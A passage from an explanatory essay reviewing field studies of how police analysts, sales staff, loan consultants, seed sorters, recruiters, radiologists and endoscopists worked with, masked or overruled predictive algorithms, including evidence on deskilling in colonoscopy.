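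The best evidence of how much weight the intelligence department's advice carried is a disagreement in June 2018. CAS had predicted a high level of nuisance, and Louisa had added a suspect to the slide for a briefing. Several patrol officers objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him merely for nuisance. They may well have known more about him than she did. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link". The commander formally settled the matter, but trusted the source without looking at its reasons.

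### Could managers have noticed?

The managers never noticed that the intelligence officers had replaced the predictions. The officers hid their methods, but the managers could easily have found out by asking where a recommendation came from or by comparing the slide with the map. Instead, they looked at their phones during the presentations, and they had asked for as little detail as possible.

The usual ways of monitoring a system would have missed the change. Counting how often managers departed from the advice would have given the same result whether the advice came from CAS or from Excel. The managers' written explanations were also misleading. In one email, they said they were placing a specialized team in an area for two weeks on the basis of "the home and car burglary predictions". An auditor reading it would have concluded that CAS strongly influenced deployment.

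The managers became more confident when burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, while the intelligence officers were still acting as interpreters. The station won a national award for the largest reduction, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg points out that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. Chance may also have helped, since the station with the largest fall in the country is likely to have been lucky. Even if the police had caused the fall, it would be hard to tell whether the predictions, the officers' additions or the extra attention to burglary were responsible, because by then the officers were discarding most of what CAS predicted.

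The managers responded by giving the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings, to make crime predictions more central. The managers' trust in the data increased the influence of the intelligence officers, who were coming to trust CAS less. Patrol officers also overlooked that the data-based advice contained a colleague's judgment, which was harder to see and question because the advice was connected with an algorithm. One patrol officer thought it better not to rely blindly on a neighborhood officer, who might be subjective and have "his own agenda", when the data might point to something else.

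The intelligence officers' advice may have been as good as CAS's predictions, or better. They used more sources than CAS did, and they caught predictions of car burglaries in places where cars weren't allowed. The study didn't measure whether their recommendations prevented more crime than the original predictions would have. Managers might have approved of the change if they had known about it. But they thought they were relying on an algorithm that the intelligence officers had explained to them, so they never decided whether to trust the officers' own judgment instead.

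### The end of the system

The police stopped using neighborhood statistics in CAS after 2022. According to the official description in the Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the later version counted incidents in and around each square over 12 weeks, as well as known suspects living nearby. The police phased the system out from December 1, 2025, about ten years after its official start.

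The police stopped using CAS quietly, and the newspaper NRC reported it in February 2026. Answering questions from parliament, justice minister Van Weel (2026) wrote in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that CAS had helped several police teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear. The criteria drawn up for it no longer met current standards, and the police had concluded that fixing its shortcomings wasn't worth the effort.

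Van Weel also assured parliament that CAS assessed areas and never people, and that the police always needed further information and a human judgment before acting. Both statements fit what Waardenburg saw. At the station she studied, staff used their own judgment to pick the hotspots, add suspects and eventually replace the predictions, and the managers formally in charge didn't know how much of the advice came from that judgment.

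## Sales staff who pretended to use an algorithm

The intelligence officers in the Dutch police presented their own judgment as advice from data, and their influence grew. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2020) describes how, a few years earlier, account managers at a large telecommunications company pretended to follow an algorithm while relying on their own judgment, and lost their jobs partly as a result. This surprised the researchers, because staff who only pretend to comply with a new system usually do so to keep it from changing their work.

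Several publications draw on the same two years of fieldwork. *Crunching the numbers* (Pachidi, 2016) presents it as one study of how the company's corporate sales department took up analytics. The software therefore dates from 2016 or earlier and was a predictive tool, not a language model. *Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) lists 77 recorded interviews with account managers and the sales managers, marketers and analysts around them, as well as 85 hours of observation and 66 documents. The researchers could not join customer visits because of confidentiality, so they know that part of the job only from what account managers told them.

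### How account managers knew their customers

The company, which the researchers call TelCo, had 100 account managers selling phone and internet services to other businesses. In the division for large customers, each manager looked after 15 to 20 companies. In the division for smaller customers, two account managers shared 250 to 300 companies.

The account managers spent much of their time on what they called farming, which meant maintaining relationships that might eventually lead to an order. They took their contacts to lunch and soccer games, and kept track of their families. A contact who trusted an account manager might mention early that their firm was about to open a new office, so the account manager could make an offer before a competitor did.

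The account managers also decided where to put their effort. Management set yearly revenue targets, which determined the account managers' bonuses, and a sales manager reviewed their biggest opportunities with them every month. But each account manager drew up a plan for the year and chose each week whom to call or visit and which products to bring up. Alex, the researchers' composite account manager, contacted customers well before their contracts ran out and ranked the other opportunities by date. Sales managers had the formal authority to direct this work, but the account managers had most of the real authority over whom to call.

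Account managers were also used to only appearing to comply with a system. TelCo required them to have a sales lead for every product range with every customer, and its customer database listed "white spots" where a lead was missing. When a customer plainly had no interest in a product, an account manager could record this but would then have to defend it. Some instead entered a fake lead worth one euro because, as one explained, "then you're off the hook."

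They also hid the size of large deals. A €1 million opportunity attracted questions from managers and offers of help from specialists who wanted a share of the bonus. It could also raise the account manager's target for the next year, or prompt the large-customer division to claim the customer. To avoid this, an account manager might enter €100,000 instead. The system's forecast counted 40% of a lead's value, so the deal added €40,000 to expected revenue instead of €400,000. At this early stage only the account manager could edit the figure, and the software kept no record of the change. Many account managers kept the real numbers in their own Excel files.

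This was fairly well known inside the department. The manager of sales intelligence told the researchers that account managers and their sales managers used real data between themselves and put other data in the system "so that those jerks from the headquarters won't bother me". Faking entries let account managers meet the rules while still choosing whom to call, and this may have encouraged them to treat the algorithm the same way.

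### Two views of what a customer needs

The algorithm came from a group of data scientists who did not know how selling worked. They compiled large sets of historical data and built models to predict what customers would need, so that account managers could use the predictions instead of their contacts to find sales opportunities.

*What Happens When Analytics Lands in the Organization?*, an early conference paper by Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, contrasts the analysts' algorithmic view of knowledge with the account managers' intuition and rules of thumb. They disagreed about what kind of information mattered. In *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists*, Pachidi and Huysman (2024) found that the two groups never managed to combine their ways of working.

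The account managers' doubts were reasonable. *Organizational intelligence in the digital age* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2018) uses a telecom sales department as its running example and points out that such models often leave out the personal relationship with the customer, an important source for understanding the customer's behavior. People also tend to treat a model as objective even though it contains its builders' assumptions. Someone who has to act only on the model's output stops learning from direct experience, much as the doctors who stayed away from the CT scanner stopped learning to read its images.

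But the account managers had a stake in the answer, since their standing depended on the idea that selling required their contacts. Two people with 300 customers can't know all of them well, so a model might have helped most with the customers they knew least.

### How pretending led to adoption

The account managers said they were using the model to find opportunities but carried on mostly as before. Pachidi and her co-authors call this symbolic conformity. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), an article about the study, Pachidi says it is common at work and often unreflective, and that people play along with a new system because they have no time to question it or don't want to look like bad colleagues. Researchers had generally seen it as a safety valve that lets people keep their own ways of working without open conflict.

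The data scientists wanted the new approach to succeed. They responded by "hiding the account managers' limited use of the data-enabled ways" and proclaiming a great success, which the study calls symbolic advocacy.

The data scientists could present the model as a success because the account managers said they were using it, and an open refusal would have undermined that claim. The more successful the model appeared, the more awkward it presumably became for an account manager to admit not using it. Managers therefore heard the same thing from two groups who disagreed about almost everything else. This agreement was weaker evidence than it would normally be, because both groups had a motive to say it, though the motives were opposite. The account managers wanted to be left alone, and the data scientists wanted to expand.

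Management came to see the technology as effective and implemented it fully. Sales work now started from the model's predictions, which eventually made the account managers redundant. They had helped persuade management that the company could sell without their expertise, although they had been using that expertise all along.

*Acting on Analytics* argues that numbers have little influence in an organization unless people understand and trust them, and that even then the people who see the numbers may be unable to act. In one of its examples, an analysis recommended hiring more staff, but this didn't happen because the people running the process had no say over hiring. At TelCo, the people expected to use the predictions didn't trust them, but managers did, and they had the right to reorganize the department.

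### A regime of knowing

Pachidi and her co-authors describe what changed as a "regime of knowing". By this they mean the shared understanding in a workplace of what is worth knowing, what people should do to find it out, and who has the authority to decide such matters. At TelCo, all three changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What is worth knowing | How the customer's business and people are doing | What the model predicts about the customer |
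| How to find it out | Personal contact and long relationships | Processing large sets of past data |
| Who has authority over it | Account managers | Data scientists and the managers who rely on their models |

The idea is useful because authority over an individual decision depends partly on what counts as a good reason for it. Under the old regime, an account manager could justify a visit by saying that the customer's director had seemed unhappy at lunch. Under the new one, that counts as an anecdote, and their boss will ask what the model predicted. The account manager may still be free to reject any single recommendation, but will find it hard to defend.

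The concept also helps explain why the account managers misjudged the danger. They protected their freedom to choose whom to call, which the model hardly affected at first, but they didn't challenge the data scientists' account of how the company came to know its customers. Management later used that account to decide whether it needed account managers at all. The concept doesn't explain why the regime changed when it did. *Make Way for the Algorithms* attributes the timing to the way the two pretences reinforced each other.

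### What false figures can do

While the account managers were pretending to use the model, a survey of their use would have overstated its influence, because they still held most of the real authority over whom to call. But their managers acted on the false reports that the model was guiding sales, which helped shift authority away from the account managers until the model did guide sales.

Suppose, for example, that the department closes 100 deals in a month. Account managers found 90 of them through their contacts, and the model pointed them to the other 10. To look cooperative, they credit the model with 60. A manager reading the figures will conclude that 40 deals depend on what account managers know, when 90 do. The error grows when account managers do better. If they find another 20 deals through their contacts and still credit the model with 60% of the total, its apparent contribution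 rises to 72 deals, although it still found only 10.

Usage figures can be misleading even if nobody lies. An account manager who has already planned 20 calls may find that eight of those customers are on the model's list. She can truthfully report that she called eight customers the model recommended, even though the list didn't change whom she called. Determining whether the list had any influence requires knowing whom she would have called without it.

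It is also impossible to tell from total sales whether the model works, because they combine its contribution with that of the people who ignore it. Judging the model requires a comparison. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment that varied how salespeople worked with an AI system, including their training, their incentives and who had the authority to decide. Salespeople did better when the arrangement suited their way of thinking. When it didn't, they could do worse than the baseline, partly because they didn't use the system. Low use at TelCo is therefore weak evidence that the model was bad, since the account managers may have been ignoring good advice.

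The answer may also differ from one customer to the next. The American Marketing Association's *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2024) summarizes research which found that the success of tools for predicting customer departures depends heavily on the customer's likelihood of leaving and past revenue, and on the salesperson's abilities and view of technology. TelCo might have done best to use the model for some customers and account managers for others. But because it received false reports about who was using the model, it had no good way to find out which approach worked better for which customers.

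The study warns against luring managers into radical change "without any real evidence" that the new way works better. The old way lacked such evidence too, because account managers' sales records could not show how many customers would have bought anyway.

### Would the change have come without the pretence?

Management may have wanted to replace the account managers from the start. A hundred salespeople with bonuses and lunch budgets cost a lot, and many companies at the time were enthusiastic about analytics. If the directors had already decided, they would have welcomed good news from the data scientists but not needed it. They may also have known that some entries in the customer database were false. Pachidi and colleagues saw signs that higher management tolerated some of these entries, and one account manager described hearing that the figures should look prettier for head office.

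The fieldwork can't rule this out. *Playing the Numbers Game* reports only two interviews with directors and acknowledges that having so few made it hard to describe the directors' part in the numbers games. The researchers knew much more about what account managers and data scientists were doing than about what the directors, who made the final decision, wanted.

However, companies don't always come to rely on a system that their staff pretend to use. *Human Resource Analytics and HR Practice*, a doctoral thesis, examines why personnel managers have accepted analytics symbolically but still connect it only loosely to their daily work. A company can apparently go on like this for a long time. TelCo also had a group that reported the pretended use as success, and managers who were ready to act on the report.

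The study gives good reason to believe that the pretence made the model look effective, but weaker reason to believe that the account managers would otherwise have kept their jobs. Judging that would require management's plans from before the model arrived, or a similar department whose staff openly said they weren't using it. Open refusal might have ended just as badly, since managers could have blamed the staff for being stubborn and imposed the model anyway, but managers would have known that nobody had yet tried it properly.

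## Loan officers, seed sorters and recruiters who explain AI decisions

Unlike TelCo's account managers, who pretended to follow a model while making their own decisions, many loan officers at a large German bank (called loan consultants there) explained a system's decisions to customers as if they rested on banking expertise. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares these consultants with seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. In all three workplaces, management had given a core decision to a predictive AI system, and staff who could no longer easily overrule it still had to present the results.

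The three researchers belonged to the same group, and each was already studying one of the workplaces when they noticed the similarity.

| | Bank | Plant-breeding company | Consumer goods firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 135,000 | About 3,000 | Over 200,000 |
| Fieldwork | January 2019 to January 2025 | March 2021 to April 2023 | October 2018 to April 2022 |
| Observation | About 31 days | About 170 days | About 180 days |
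| People interviewed | 55 loan consultants, 15 customers | 15 seed sorters, 8 supply chain managers | 35 recruiters, 21 senior managers |
| Decision the system took over | Whether to grant a loan, and on what terms | Which seeds to keep | Which applicants to interview |

For the consumer goods firm, the paper also gives a total of 46 interviews, which doesn't match its breakdown. All three systems learned patterns from past data, and none was a language model.

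Mayer and colleagues study experts' authority over clients, the standing that makes clients accept what they are told. Experts need this as well as the power to decide, because even a doctor with every right to prescribe a drug achieves nothing if the patient doesn't take it. A loan consultant can lose all say over loans and still have customers who trust what she tells them about loans. In these workplaces, management openly took away the power to decide, and the staff tried to keep or gain authority over clients.

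### How the bank automated its loans

Before 2017, consultants decided on loans and set the terms. They had to follow standard rules, such as not lending to unemployed people, but in a borderline case they could approve a loan at a higher interest rate. They also gave reasons for refusals that customers could recognize, for example by pointing to existing debts and warning that another loan would make things worse.

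Under the new system, a consultant entered the customer's data, clicked "make a decision" and saw whether the bank would grant the loan and on what terms. If the bank refused the loan, the system also produced a page of bullet points giving reasons. The consultant could not change the decision or the interest rate.

Management expected more consistent and objective decisions and fewer defaults. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) give further reasons for adopting the system at what is apparently the same bank, since the number of employees and the year of the system match. Online banks were processing loans in days, while this bank took weeks. It also had too few qualified loan consultants and too many service staff, whom it preferred to keep. Strich and colleagues interviewed 53 people at the bank and 11 at the system's vendor in 2019.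 They report that decisions became immediate, defaults fell, and service staff could work as loan consultants. They give no default figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the system.

Loan consultants' discretion had its own problems before the AI system. Strich and colleagues give the example of a customer called Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. Tim sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank, but his consultant approves the loan because they have known each other privately for years. The new system rejects his application because his debts are too high, though a consultant might always have refused a stranger with the same finances.

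The vendor had earlier supplied the bank with a tool that only made recommendations, which consultants could ignore. The 2017 version took away the consultants' formal and real authority, at least for private loans of up to $100,000. The bank had chosen the system, but its managers didn't gain control of individual loans either. Only a few people at the vendor knew the decision rules, and they did not share them with anyone at the bank. When repayment data indicated that people who had recently moved to Germany defaulted more often, the vendor's management board approved a new criterion, and the system began refusing anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months.

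Some experienced consultants kept a little influence by entering false data. One described changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two, which might turn a refusal into an approval. The vendor could detect such changes and usually let isolated cases pass, but it intervened when a branch made many.

### Reasons the consultants made up

Consultants often could not understand the bullet points. One wondered how the bank could refuse someone with an above-average income and no debts because of an "unstable financial situation". They also feared for their jobs, since customers could enter their own data online. So they kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave reasons from their own experience. Mayer and colleagues call this masking.

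Some of these reasons were made up. One consultant found it convenient to say that inflation or changes in the currency market had led to new income thresholds. "How should the customer know?" the consultant said. Other consultants blamed a negative credit history.

The researchers describe one conversation in which a consultant looked at the screen and told a customer that the bank had refused his application because of a problematic credit history. The customer was surprised and said he had no outstanding debts and no idea what could be in his record. The consultant kept arguing that there must be a negative entry the customer didn't know about. The customer looked puzzled, paused and said, "Mhm, okay, weird." The paper doesn't report what was on the screen, so credit history may have been the system's actual reason. But the consultant didn't show the customer any such entry, and the customer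 had no way to tell whether there was one.

To contest a refusal, a customer has to know the reason for it. Suppose the system refuses a customer because her file has the wrong date for her move to Germany, showing that she arrived only four months ago. If the consultant tells her this, she can prove the correct date and apply again. If the consultant mentions her credit history instead, she will probably ask the credit agency for her record, find nothing wrong with it and not know what to do next.

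She is also likely to argue with the consultant, who can't change the decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) mentions European rules promoting human intervention in automated decisions, but these won't occur to her if she thinks a person has already decided. The bullet points were so vague that even an honest consultant could not always have given her the real reason. But if the consultant had said "the system refused this, and I don't understand why", she would at least have known where the decision came from.

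Strich and colleagues found that newcomers among the consultants, including former service desk staff, were happy to show customers the system's refusal because it ended the discussion. These newcomers had never made loan decisions themselves, so they had less expertise to defend. Their customers could see where the decision came from but weren't necessarily better able to contest it, because the newcomers presented it as final and sometimes couldn't explain it.

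Most customers of the consultants who masked the system didn't object. They applied for a loan only once every few years and assumed that the consultant knew more than they did. "Okay, if you say so; I guess you know best," one of them said. They could also try another bank. Consultants therefore heard little criticism and saw no need to change their approach. But *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports that several customers had noticed the consultants' confusion and doubted whether they understood the decisions at all, and that some moved to a competitor.

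By the final field visit in 2025, management had begun to see a problem: the bank's business depended on branches and personal advice, but its consultants now added little to either the decision or the explanation. One manager worried that customers would feel the technology did everything and go straight to a digital bank. Mayer and colleagues report no concern among managers that customers were hearing false reasons.

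The bank was more automated than most German lenders seem to be. According to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, most credit checks still use fixed if-then rules, and systems that learn are not yet common. Many banks sort applications into green, yellow and red. Front-desk staff have no say in green or red cases, but risk analysts review the yellow ones and make the final decision. A person is therefore more likely to consider an unusual application at such a bank. Even so, HIIG found that consumers often have little idea why a decision was made.

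### Seed sorters who learned to read the images

The seed sorters had judged quality by sight and touch, reaching into bags and rubbing the seeds between their fingers. They chose which of 150 parameters, such as color or shape, to use in sorting a batch. Then they told supply chain managers how much good seed to expect, and the managers decided which buyer would get it.

In 2017 the company's board decided to invest in an AI system to assess each seed individually, so that the company no longer had to rely on what one developer called guessing. The new machines combined X-ray, chlorophyll and ordinary light images with machine learning. They separated the seeds immediately, so sorters had no chance to overrule them. The sorters now loaded the machines, switched them on and off and cleaned the floor. One sorter admitted that they sometimes disagreed with a result but later heard that the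 buyers were satisfied.

The sorters still had to explain the results, and at first they masked the system much as the loan consultants did. If the machine rejected a large part of a batch, a sorter would look at the seeds and blame their color or size, without knowing whether the model had used either. This worked until supply chain managers tried to use the explanations to choose a country where a batch would grow well. An answer like "color" didn't help them, and one manager complained in a team meeting. The managers worked with the same sorters all the time, so the sorters soon learned that their answers weren't good enough.

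The seed sorters began studying the machine's images and noticed small differences in texture and internal structure that they had not used before. They wondered whether these differences meant that plants would come up late or unevenly, so they ran small research projects comparing features in the images with results in the field. They also began meeting with the managers every week to show them the images, explain what they thought the patterns meant and ask where each batch was going. Mayer and colleagues call this practice enhancing, because the sorters added knowledge that the system's reports didn't contain.

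The sorters mostly explained the seeds, and those explanations are easier to check than explanations of the model. If a sorter says that a batch will come up unevenly, someone can plant it and see. A supply chain manager can use that prediction even if the model rejected the other seeds for a different reason. But a refused loan applicant needs the actual reason, because they need to understand the decision itself.

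The sorters never regained the power to sort, but they gained influence over where the company sent its seed, which managers had previously decided. Managers who were unsure about a batch asked them for advice. Like the intelligence officers in the Dutch police, the sorters became influential by interpreting a system that others found hard to understand, but they did so openly and taught managers how to read the images.

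Karačić's 2025 dissertation, *Reframing AI*, describes the sorters as laborers traditionally regarded as low-skilled who became important contributors to the company's knowledge. This is slightly at odds with the comparative study, in which managers had valued the sorters' expertise all along. Both may be true, since a company can depend on people's skill while giving their job little status.

Buyers outside the company were in a weaker position. When one complained, a supply chain manager might call a sorter, who examined the images and said the seed was good. Sometimes the manager blamed the buyer for not taking care of the seed and refused a refund. The sorter may well have been right, but the buyer relied on evidence that the seller had produced and interpreted.

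### Recruiters who put the score on a slide

The recruiters had little authority over their clients to begin with. They chose applicants for interviews using resumes, test scores and motivation letters, then presented them to senior managers in a ten-minute briefing. The managers thought they were better judges of who would succeed in their departments, and some complained that recruiters were wasting their time. This mattered because the recruiters' appraisals depended partly on how many candidates passed the interviews.

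In 2018 the firm introduced a system that scored applicants by comparing their personality traits with those of successful employees. Recruiters no longer saw resumes or motivation letters and rejected applicants who scored below a threshold by clicking a "filter out" button. But they welcomed the system because they expected managers to find data harder to dismiss than a recruiter's opinion. They put the scores and word clouds of personality traits on their slides and avoided adding their own judgment, which Mayer and colleagues call showcasing.

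Managers were impressed at first, then started asking what the numbers meant. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiter said it was low, and the manager asked why. At the end of 2019, the recruiters began a four-month project with the developers to produce a clearer automatic report. They wrote a description for each score and chose groups of high- and low-performing employees for comparison. They also had the report highlight weak traits and suggest interview questions about them. The researchers call this calibrating.

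The new report depended on choices the recruiters had made, though it looked like the system's own work. Suppose a candidate scores 60 on some trait, the firm's high performers average 75, and all its employees average 58. The candidate looks weak compared with the high performers but slightly above average compared with all employees. A manager who sees only the first comparison may spend much of the interview on a weakness that the second would not have suggested.

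Managers started using the reports in this way, telling candidates that AI had found them low on a trait and asking for examples. One manager had doubts about a candidate's motivation but favored hiring her, partly because she had the highest score. Recruiters presented their own choices as the system's output, so these managers were likely to underestimate the recruiters' role. Bank customers had instead underestimated the system's role, because consultants hid it.

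It is less clear how much decision-making power the recruiters had lost. *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes the system's first months at what is apparently the same firm, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee positions. The recruiters had agreed on a fixed threshold for rejection, but they changed it when a program received too few applications. They could demand a score of at least 85% for a popular program in Germany, but not for a less popular one in Britain. They also made exceptions for applicants just below the threshold. Recruiters therefore still had a say in who was rejected.

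Senior managers kept the final hiring decision but, like the building directors in Feldman's housing department, they could choose only from a pool that others had already filtered. One sales manager was furious that he couldn't hire his own intern, who had done well in the job but failed the AI assessment.

The firm wanted its filtering to treat applicants consistently and reduce personal bias, and a pilot had found that assessors favored extroverts, although the firm's top performers were less extroverted than its average employee. But the pilot used only 40 top performers, a small group for learning which of more than 150 skills and traits matter. By spring 2019, an HR manager was asking whether the assessment worked at all, because human assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. That disagreement doesn't show whether the assessment or the human assessors were right.

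The HR department as a whole seems to have gained from the change. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2025), in *Is There Fairness in AI?*, studied the HR department of a large international company that introduced AI in hiring, and found that HR's way of treating candidates fairly displaced those of other experts. The recruiters' longer-term outlook is uncertain. One said that their dream was to "let the tool speak for itself", which would leave managers with little reason to value recruiters. Mayer and colleagues think this could eventually undermine the recruiters' authority, but their fieldwork ended too early to tell.

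### Why the explanations differed

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences to two features of the relationship between staff and clients. Loan consultants and seed sorters, whose clients valued their expertise, hid the system to protect that regard. Recruiters, whose clients doubted their expertise, displayed the system openly. Whether these habits changed depended on how much contact staff had with clients. Sorters and recruiters met the same managers repeatedly and heard their objections, while loan consultants usually saw a customer once.

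The explanation is plausible, but three cases can't establish it, because the workplaces differed in many other ways. Seed sorters could test their interpretations by checking whether the seeds grew. Supply chain managers and senior managers were colleagues of the people advising them, whereas bank customers were outsiders who could leave. Newcomers at the bank dealt with the same kind of customers through the same system as the experienced consultants, yet they showed the refusals openly. This suggests that clients' respect wasn't the only influence, and that what staff had to lose may have mattered as much.

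The importance of repeated contact puts people who deal with an organization only occasionally at a disadvantage. A supply chain manager who got a useless answer could complain at the next team meeting, but a refused borrower had no such opportunity. Yet the loan decision affected the borrower far more directly than a badly explained batch of seed affected the manager.

Mayer and colleagues point out that language models could change this by explaining outputs directly to clients or helping staff tailor their explanations. But a model that doesn't have the actual reason for a refusal can only suggest likely ones, as the consultants did, and customers might find a fluent answer fitted to their circumstances harder to doubt than a vague remark about credit history.

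## Doctors who can overrule an AI diagnosis

Unlike the German bank's loan consultants, who could not change the system's decisions, radiologists at a large American teaching hospital could overrule their AI tools, and in two of three departments they usually kept to their own view. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 of these radiologists over ten months from January 2019. The researchers observed for more than 500 hours at the hospital, which they call Urbanside, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The tools, which long predate the AI of late 2026, were neural networks that marked suspicious spots on an image or estimated a child's bone age, without giving reasons.

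The radiologists first formed their own judgment and then looked at the tool's result. In all three departments, the two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw. The radiologist could still change her mind at this stage, so a difference was not yet an override. Lebovitz and colleagues describe how often radiologists changed their minds only in words such as "regularly" and "rarely", so readers can't calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that people don't follow.

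### Why only one department used the results

The chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, regularly changed their minds. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in on it, scrolled through the neighboring slices of the CT scan, adjusted the contrast and compared older scans. One of them, Dr. T, had finished his analysis when the tool marked three spots he hadn't flagged. He examined each one, rejected the first and added the other two to his diagnosis. He never learned why the tool had marked them, but the scan was detailed enough for him to find his own reasons. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation practices". It took extra time, but the radiologists thought it worthwhile because lung nodules are easy to miss behind a rib or among hundreds of similar white circles.

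Breast radiologists read images from more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool kept marking things they had already seen and dismissed, such as scars or calcium deposits that had been stable for years. After years of this, they glanced at the marks and moved on. They also refused to dismiss a concern just because the tool hadn't marked it.

The pediatric radiologists had welcomed their tool, which agreed with specialists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of published test cases. They worked out bone age by comparing one x-ray of the hand with textbook pictures for ages one year apart. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and when the radiologists disagreed with it, they could only recheck the same x-ray against the same textbook. Urbanside had not adopted an existing technique for highlighting the parts of the x-ray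 that most affected the tool's result.

Real authority over diagnoses therefore stayed with the radiologists. The chest tool influenced many diagnoses, but only after a radiologist had examined its result and agreed. The breast and pediatric radiologists mostly ignored their tools' results, so they decided much as they had before. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that using a tool without questioning it comes close to automation, but that is true of people who accept its results blindly, not of these radiologists.

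The researchers had no long-term health outcomes, so it is unknown whether patients benefited. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back about an area the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague judged the area benign. If the tool was right, following it would have spared the patient a second visit.

The chest radiologists had also begun to depend on their tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged the technician, phoned, put the case aside and returned to it several minutes later. She went through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without the tool. She could still do so because she had trained by reading scans herself.

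### Surgical trainees with little to do

New equipment can take that kind of practice away from the next generation. *Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) compares how surgeons learn traditional and robotic surgery, drawing on two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. The robots made no recommendations and moved as the surgeon at the console directed, so the study concerns training rather than deference to a machine.

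Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs the trainee. With a robot, the surgeon can operate alone, and will be faster and make fewer mistakes that way. Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, writes that a trainee would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic operation. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), he says that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice", and that many graduate with a license to use the robot but without crucial skills.

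Only a minority of trainees became competent at robotic surgery, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialized in robotics early at the expense of general training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and operated with little supervision. Some sought out departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than they did. Those surgeons were more willing to let them operate, partly because they were less able to spot the trainees' mistakes.

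Beane also describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank, where junior analysts pulled reports from valuation software and passed them to senior partners to interpret. One group ignored this division of labor and did the analysis together. They were slower and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but they discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. The bank might never have learned this if the juniors had only passed on the reports.

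### Colonoscopy in Poland

Established experts may also lose skills when a tool takes over the work that kept them in practice, which is called deskilling. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

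The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result was much the same after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

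However, the clinics' caseload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. That is possible, but the count excludes the suspended screening colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

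A change in patients seems the bigger problem. The second group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, but included more men, which would raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the groups probably remain after the statistical adjustment. She also points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, which could strongly affect how much they found.

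On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier 28.4%. They may have lost skill, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any loss of skill seems to have affected detection of less dangerous growths.

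A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then reported a trial at three Norwegian clinics in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies. The Norwegian trial counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

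| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the start and the end. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

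Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary effect would fit Osmani's other point, that three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill and that they may only have changed their habits. A changed habit can harm patients just as much while it lasts. A tool is most likely to fail while doctors are using it regularly, as the Polish doctors were.

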